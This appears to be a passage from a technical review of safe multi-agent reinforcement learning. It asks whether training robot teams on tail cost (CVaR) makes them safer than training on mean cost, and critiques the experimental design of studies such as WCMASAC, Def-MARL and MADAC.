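The experiments with unfamiliar and erratic partners measured harm as lost reward. To find out whether training on tail cost makes a team safer than training on mean cost, researchers have to record cost separately from reward and measure its tail. Multi-agent experiments rarely do this, so much of the evidence comes from single-agent experiments.

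### What a fair test needs

Suppose the warehouse's designer wants to know whether to train the robots on the worst tenth of shifts or on the average shift. The cleanest experiment is to train two teams with the same algorithm, networks and amount of data, changing only the risk level α, which is 0.1 for the worst tenth and 1 for the average. If the tail-trained team also gets a newer algorithm, the designer can't tell which change caused any difference in the results.

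*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) compares a single agent under a CVaR constraint with an unconstrained, risk-neutral baseline, so any gap between them combines the effects of the constraint and of risk aversion. The label "tail-aware" can also mislead. *BCPPO* keeps its limit on the mean cost and adds a penalty where separately trained cost critics disagree, so its results provide evidence about allowing for critic error but little about CVaR.

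For a fair comparison, the teams trained on expected cost and tail cost need the same amount of tuning. If a researcher tries seven penalty weights for a new method but runs the baseline once with default settings, the new method has had seven chances to do well and the baseline has had only one.

Giving both teams the same budget isn't quite fair either. CVaR is never lower than the mean, so a CVaR limit of 25 is at least as strict as a mean limit of 25. The tail-trained team may have a lower mean cost and a lower return just because its limit is tighter. The designer should therefore also train the mean-cost team with several lower budgets, then compare tail costs between teams with about the same return. Tetteh and Fleming call this a comparison at *held return*. Without it, a team could get the best tail cost by parking its robots beside the packing tables.

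The test also needs many episodes, run after training. Policy B, which jams in 5% of shifts at a cost of 200, has a true CVaR of 100 at α = 0.1. With 100 test shifts, the worst tenth contains ten shifts, and each jam among them adds 20 to the estimate. The standard error is about 44. There is a 4% chance of seeing at most one jam, which would make B look tail-safe with a budget of 25. With 1,000 test shifts, the standard error falls to about 14.

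More test shifts only improve the estimate of how one trained policy performs. The same algorithm can learn a different policy from a different random seed, so the designer also needs several training runs. For a team, the tail should be measured on total cost, and the robots should choose actions in the test as they will at work. Tetteh and Fleming tested their single agents on the average action, with no randomness. If the warehouse robots were tested this way, the results could miss jams caused by unlucky random choices.

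Researchers should measure mean cost, tail cost and return on the same episodes, and report α, the budget and the episode length. According to Tetteh and Fleming, McCarthy and colleagues measured tail cost over the worst half and the worst quarter of 400-step episodes, with a budget of 10. Tetteh and Fleming used the worst tenth of 1,000-step episodes, with a budget of 25. The two sets of figures can't be compared directly, although some of the tasks have the same names.

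### WCMASAC against its expected-cost twin

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Cost Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization*, ran a multi-agent experiment close to this design. They compared their method, WCMASAC, which limits the CVaR of cost, with Constrained-HASAC, a baseline they built that limits the mean of the team's joint cost. Both extend HASAC, a multi-agent form of soft actor-critic with no safety constraint.

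In each of the six tasks, agents control different joints of a simulated robot. In one, two agents each move four joints of a four-legged robot called Ant. In another, six agents each move one joint of a two-dimensional runner called HalfCheetah. The agents receive more reward for moving faster, but they must not exceed a speed threshold.

| Method | Limit on cost | Average reward | Average cost |
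|---|---|---|---|
| HASAC | None | Highest | Far above the limit |
| WCMASAC | CVaR | Above MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on all six tasks | Within the limit on all six |
| Constrained-HASAC | Mean | Above MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on all six tasks | Within the limit on all six |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | Mean | Lower | Occasionally over the limit on three tasks |
| MACPO | Mean | Lower | Over the limit on most tasks |

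WCMASAC had a lower cost and a higher reward than MACPO on every task. But Constrained-HASAC, which constrains only the mean cost, also had a higher reward than MACPO and stayed within the cost limits. Much of the gain must therefore come from features that WCMASAC and Constrained-HASAC share, such as reusing stored experience or the bonus for random actions. Liu and colleagues attribute the safety of both methods to modelling the tail of the costs, but this explanation fits Constrained-HASAC poorly because it constrains the mean.

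The comparison between the twin algorithms is more informative. WCMASAC had the lower average cost on both versions of Ant, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d, but not on the two HalfCheetah tasks. Both twins had lower costs than MAPPO-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah, but WCMASAC had slightly higher costs than MAPPO-Lagrangian on Ant and Hopper. Liu and colleagues attribute these higher costs to WCMASAC's greater exploration.

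The main results report average cost, so they don't establish that WCMASAC has a better tail than Constrained-HASAC. In the warehouse example, B has a lower average cost than A (10 against 12), even though B jams regularly and A's cost is steady. One would also expect a stricter limit to lower the average. To separate that effect from the effect of tail-cost training, Liu and colleagues would have to train Constrained-HASAC with lower mean limits and then compare tails at equal reward. The main paper also doesn't state how many training runs the curves average.

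Another complication is that they formally define CVaR in the form that fails when many episodes have the same cost. Code that followed this definition literally would stop being risk-averse once the team exceeded the speed threshold in fewer than a fraction α of episodes, just as the team became fairly safe. A critic that averages its highest quantiles would avoid the problem.

Liu and colleagues also varied the risk level, using settings that correspond to α = 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01. As α fell, the agents earned less reward and had substantially lower costs. At α = 0.99 the CVaR is almost the mean, so this sweep is a second comparison of expected-cost and tail-cost training, with everything else held fixed.

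Some of that effect would appear even if α only tightened the limit. Suppose that episode costs always follow an exponential distribution, in which larger costs are rarer. The CVaR is then the mean multiplied by 1 + ln(1/α).

| α | CVaR as a multiple of the mean | Highest mean allowed by a CVaR limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 24.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.69 | 14.8 |
| 0.01 | 5.61 | 4.5 |

In this case, lowering α from 0.99 to 0.01 has exactly the same effect as cutting the mean budget from 24.8 to 4.5. The sweep therefore shows that lowering α makes a team more cautious, but a lower mean budget might have done so with the same loss of reward.

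Multi-agent experiments that measure tail cost after both expected-cost and tail-cost training are hard to find. Al Maruf and colleagues, for example, train a team to minimise the CVaR of its discounted cost and use simulations to check that the learning algorithm converges. Convergence doesn't show whether the trained team has fewer very costly episodes than one trained on expected cost.

### Measured tails in single-agent navigation

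Tetteh and Fleming measured tail costs directly, but for single agents. They first trained agents with five standard methods that limit the mean cost. Three are Lagrangian methods built on different learning algorithms, and the other two are CPO and FOCOPS, the single-agent counterparts of MACPO and MAFOCOPS. The results below are for PointGoal1, where a simulated robot has to reach goals among hazards, with a cost budget of 25 and three or four training runs per method.

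| Method | Return | Mean cost | Mean of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

On two other navigation tasks, the worst tenth had average costs between 246 and 455. Across all three tasks, tail costs were 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

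Only CPO in this table was safe on average, and it barely did the task. The other four methods exceeded the budget on average as well as in the tail, so an operator would have found a problem with them by looking at the mean. A later test on PointPush1, another navigation task, better fits the study's title, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a tail cost of 76 there, although its return was also close to zero.

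Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stronger kinds of constraint.

| Approach | How it works | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility gating | Seeks reward only in states from which the agent is predicted to stay safe; elsewhere, reduces violations | 13 |
| Budget in the state | Gives the agent the remaining budget as an input, as in Sauté RL | 4 |
| Tail-driven multiplier | Keeps a critic for mean cost, but adjusts λ using the tail of recent episodes | 12 |
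| Tail critic | Penalises the CVaR predicted by a 32-quantile critic, and adjusts λ using the tail of recent episodes | 9 |

None of the methods solved the problem. In the 17 PointGoal1 results with a full evaluation after training, a stronger penalty drove the return towards zero, while the tail cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. On the harder PointButton1, the two tail-based approaches had almost no return and tail costs of 200 to 420 at the end of training. The methods with a multiplier λ kept a high return only when λ was close to zero, and their mean costs were then far above the budget.

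Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie where the agent has to go, so that a penalty can't discourage contact without also discouraging the task. This could explain the low returns, but it doesn't explain high costs in agents that had stopped attempting the task. A robot that starts clear of fixed hazards and doesn't move should have no cost. At least some of these runs probably failed to learn even a cautious policy. SteinGate, which was not among the methods tested, kept 99% of its late-training episodes on PointGoal1 within budget. Its settings may differ, and the remaining 1% could still have very high costs, but the result is a reason not to dismiss the task.

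The navigation episodes with the highest cost accumulated it over long stretches instead of in one brief collision. A robot that tracks its accumulated cost has time to react in such episodes, so it is more surprising that including the budget in the state failed. The experiments covered only four settings of this approach, with one run each.

Tetteh and Fleming also varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, again with one training run per setting. All five agents used their own controller, which penalises predicted tail cost.

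| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Mean of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The agent earned about the same reward with one, four and eight hazards, while its tail cost grew. The two-hazard agent did not fit this pattern. It kept the largest share of episodes within budget but earned no reward, and its tail cost was still 116 because its six episodes over budget had costs of roughly 180 to 190 each. The share of episodes within budget is therefore a poor substitute for CVaR. One training run per row is not enough to establish a trend, and a second run with two hazards might have produced quite different results.

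CVaR training has worked better on simpler problems. Chow and colleagues compared CVaR-constrained and risk-neutral versions of their single-agent methods on two tasks, choosing when to stop a process and recommending advertisements. The CVaR-constrained policies had very high costs less often.

### Locomotion, where the mean was often enough

In the locomotion tasks, a robot earns reward for running but incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed threshold. Tetteh and Fleming's controller, OQ-SAC, combines a penalty on predicted tail cost with optimistic exploration adapted from ORAC. They compared it with two methods that limit the mean cost and with their own implementation of WCSAC, which uses a Gaussian tail critic. Each cell gives the return, followed by the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes.

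| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OQ-SAC (tail) | 2,868 / 0 | 877 / 1.0 | 2,656 / 0.9 | 1,617 / 10.7 |
| WCSAC (tail) | 2,756 / 0 | 1,016 / 179.8 | −683 / 4.5 | 481 / 34.3 |
| SAC-Lagrangian (mean) | 3,255 / 597 | 1,164 / 97 | 2,909 / 6.1 | 1,273 / 6.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian (mean) | 3,146 / 581 | 517 / 18 | 171 / 15 | 551 / 54 |

These are averages over three training runs, or five for OQ-SAC on Walker2d. OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on three tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d, where the other run had a tail cost of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian, which limits only the mean cost, was tail-safe in every run on Ant and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah its mean cost was 308, so it failed to keep the mean within the limit.

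WCSAC was the worst of the four on Hopper, despite penalising a tail estimate. Its Gaussian critic may partly explain this, but the tuning also differed. WCSAC had a fixed penalty weight of 5 on every task, whereas OQ-SAC's weight was set by hand for each task and ranged from 20 to 30. The original WCSAC learns this weight, so these results are weak evidence against the original method.

On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC looks far safer than SAC-Lagrangian. Tetteh and Fleming changed one part of OQ-SAC at a time to find out which parts mattered. When they replaced the tail penalty with a mean penalty, as described earlier, every policy remained tail-safe. The multi-agent literature lacks controlled comparisons like this that measure tail costs.

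| Version of OQ-SAC | HalfCheetah return | HalfCheetah tail cost | Hopper return | Hopper tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2,868 | 0 | 877 | 1.0 |
| Penalty on mean cost | 2,948 | 0 | 1,246 | 0.5 |
| No optimistic exploration | 2,908 | 0 | 1,162 | 5.4 |

On Hopper, the mean-cost variant had an average return of 1,246 over three runs, compared with 877 for the full method. The difference of 369 is smaller than its standard error of about 480, so it doesn't show that the mean is the better target. The HalfCheetah returns aren't directly comparable, because the full method trained for half as long. The agent was just as safe without the tail penalty, so that penalty can't be what made OQ-SAC safer than SAC-Lagrangian on these tasks. The hand-set penalty weight, which all three versions used, is a more likely cause.

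Lowering the mean-cost target sometimes worked too. As they had with SAC-Lagrangian, Tetteh and Fleming retrained PPO-Lagrangian with different mean-cost targets, in this case 25, 10 and 5. On Hopper, a target of 5 produced a policy with a return of 1,319 and a tail cost of zero, both better than OQ-SAC's averages. On HalfCheetah, none of the three targets made PPO-Lagrangian tail-safe. Each setting had one training run, and the comparison kept each method's best tail-safe result, which favours lucky runs.

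An agent can be safe and successful in the same episode more often in locomotion than in navigation. In 200 test episodes per task, OQ-SAC stayed within budget every time on HalfCheetah and 99.5% of the time on Walker2d, with median returns above 2,900 in those episodes. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were within budget, although some of these had a high return. On PointGoal2, the episodes within budget had almost no return. Tetteh and Fleming propose checking how common safe, high-return episodes are as a sign of whether the tail can be controlled, but they don't claim that this is a necessary or sufficient condition. Every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could explain the results.

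They also list as limitations the small number of training runs, the use of ten tail episodes for each estimate, the hand-set weights and the single cost signal. None of the tasks has a second learning agent.

These results still affect how to interpret the WCMASAC experiments, because their six tasks are multi-agent versions of the same four running robots. With a single agent, a penalty on mean cost was enough to make the tail safe on two of those robots, and an ordinary Lagrangian method did so on the other two. If the multi-agent versions behave similarly, they are poor tasks for detecting a benefit from CVaR. A better test would need policies like A and B, which earn the same reward but have different cost tails. Such policies are more likely to exist in a task where two robots can meet in a corridor than in one where different agents control the joints of a single robot.

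### When no violation is acceptable

If an operator wants the robots never to touch, the cost budget is zero, and constraints on the mean and on the tail permit the same policies. Costs are never negative, so the mean can be zero only if episodes cost zero with probability one, in which case the CVaR is also zero. Experiments with a zero budget therefore compare training methods and provide little evidence about risk attitudes.

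They do reveal a weakness of the Lagrangian baseline. With d = 0 the team can never be under budget, so λ can only rise or stay the same. In the earlier four-round example, λ started and ended at 0.5. With a budget of zero, the same four costs raise it to 1.3, 1.9, 2.3 and 2.5. It would stay at 2.5 even if the robots never touched again. Each remaining violation then has a larger effect on the policy update, which can make training unstable.

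Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, avoid the multiplier altogether. Their method, Def-MARL, turns reward into a task cost J to minimise, such as the number of late orders. A separate function h is positive whenever an agent is in an unsafe state. The team then looks for the smallest target z that it can meet safely:

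minimise z subject to h ≤ 0 and J ≤ z.

For a given target z, the agents train to minimise the larger of h, the worst violation, and J − z, where J is the number of late orders. Suppose a policy has J = 40 and h = 0.5. With an easy target of z = 60, J − z is −20, so h is larger and training reduces the violation. With a hard target of z = 30, J − z is 10, so training reduces late orders. z affects which quantity the agents reduce, but because it is subtracted and not used as a multiplier, a large z doesn't inflate the updates as a large λ does.

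The agents train with many random values of z. During execution, each agent searches for the smallest z at which it predicts no violation. In theory, the agents should then share their values and all use the largest, but in tests they performed about as well without sharing.

Zhang, So and colleagues compared Def-MARL with fixed penalties and with MAPPO-Lagrangian on eight simulated tasks, training each method three times and testing each trained team from 32 starting positions. In MAPPO-Lagrangian's official code, unlike its published pseudocode, the multiplier λ has a learning rate of 10⁻⁷. At that rate, a violation of 100 in each of 10,000 rounds would raise λ by only 0.1, so the method behaves almost like a fixed penalty. They therefore tested MAPPO-Lagrangian with two starting values of λ, and a third version with a much higher learning rate.

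| Baseline | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of 0.02, or λ starting at 1 | Generally low task cost, frequent violations |
| Fixed penalty of 0.5, or λ starting at 5 | Safer, but high task cost |
| λ with a higher learning rate | Less stable training than Def-MARL |

No baseline did well on every task, while Def-MARL achieved a low task cost and a safety rate near 100% with the same settings on all of them. In a corridor task, three agents had to pass through a narrow gap and cover three goals. Teams with weak penalties left one agent behind, while those with strong penalties focused on safety and ignored the goals. Def-MARL's team covered all three goals.

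Def-MARL is designed for zero violations but doesn't quite achieve it. Its critic networks make errors, so the designers add a safety margin, ξ, to the predictions. The margin had a clear effect on a task where three agents form a line.

| Margin ξ | Agents safe throughout | Task cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.127 |
| 0.4 (used in the main tests) | 98.6% | 0.117 |
| 0.2 | 96.5% | 0.108 |
| 0 | 93.4% | 0.102 |

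The designer still has to choose how much performance to give up for safety, although ξ seems easier to set than a penalty weight. The safety rate is also per agent, not per episode. If 2% of agents in a three-agent team become unsafe, between 2% and 6% of episodes contain a violation. When Zhang, So and colleagues trained a team with eight agents and ran it with 512, 99.5% of the agents stayed safe, which means an average run had two or three unsafe agents.

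Def-MARL also controlled three small drones flying through a real corridor and succeeded in all 16 trials. A planner that controlled each drone separately succeeded in 10, and a planner that controlled all three together succeeded in none. Both planners use a model of the drones' motion instead of learning, so these trials don't compare Def-MARL with penalty or multiplier methods. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) applies the same reformulation to agents that act in continuous time, and reports lower costs and better constraint satisfaction in simulation than existing methods.

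Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, also require safety at every step, but they account for states from which a violation is unavoidable. For example, a robot moving at full speed half a metre from a rack hasn't touched anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash. Their method, MADAC, learns which states the team can keep safe indefinitely. It scores each state by the smallest safety margin that will occur from there on, with later margins discounted, and a negative score means that a violation will occur.

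Each agent learns two policies. The safety policy is trained only to raise that score. The task policy is trained to earn reward when the team is in a state from which it can stay safe, and to imitate the safety policy otherwise. In small games with exact calculations, the procedure provably reaches a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy while keeping the team safe.

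Li and Azizan tested MADAC, the neural-network version of their method, on six tasks with HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant, using five training runs per method. The robots had to stay upright and keep to speed limits, and Ant also had to avoid walls. MADAC earned much more reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO. MAPPO-Lagrangian was about as safe as MADAC on HalfCheetah but broke the constraints more often on the other two robots. MACPO did worst, and didn't learn to avoid violations even on HalfCheetah.

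The baselines may have been at a disadvantage because Li and Azizan took their settings from the designers' public code and raised the multiplier's learning rate only for Walker2d. If that rate was 10⁻⁷ on HalfCheetah and Ant, MAPPO-Lagrangian's penalty was nearly fixed on those tasks. Methods that were safe by the end of training also weren't always safe earlier. On HalfCheetah, MADAC and MAPPO-Lagrangian both learned to run fast first, with heavy violations, and slowed down later. MACPO had fewer violations in that early period, which would matter when training real robots.

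MADAC seeks reward only where the team can stay safe, a rule that closely resembles the feasibility gating that failed for single agents in navigation. MADAC's success with running robots may therefore depend on the tasks, as OQ-SAC's success seems to. Both MADAC and Def-MARL also assume that the current state and joint action fully determine the next state. In a warehouse where a wheel can slip at any moment, parking may be the only way to eliminate the chance of contact. An operator who wants deliveries must then accept a cost budget above zero, so the choice between expected-cost and tail-cost training matters again.
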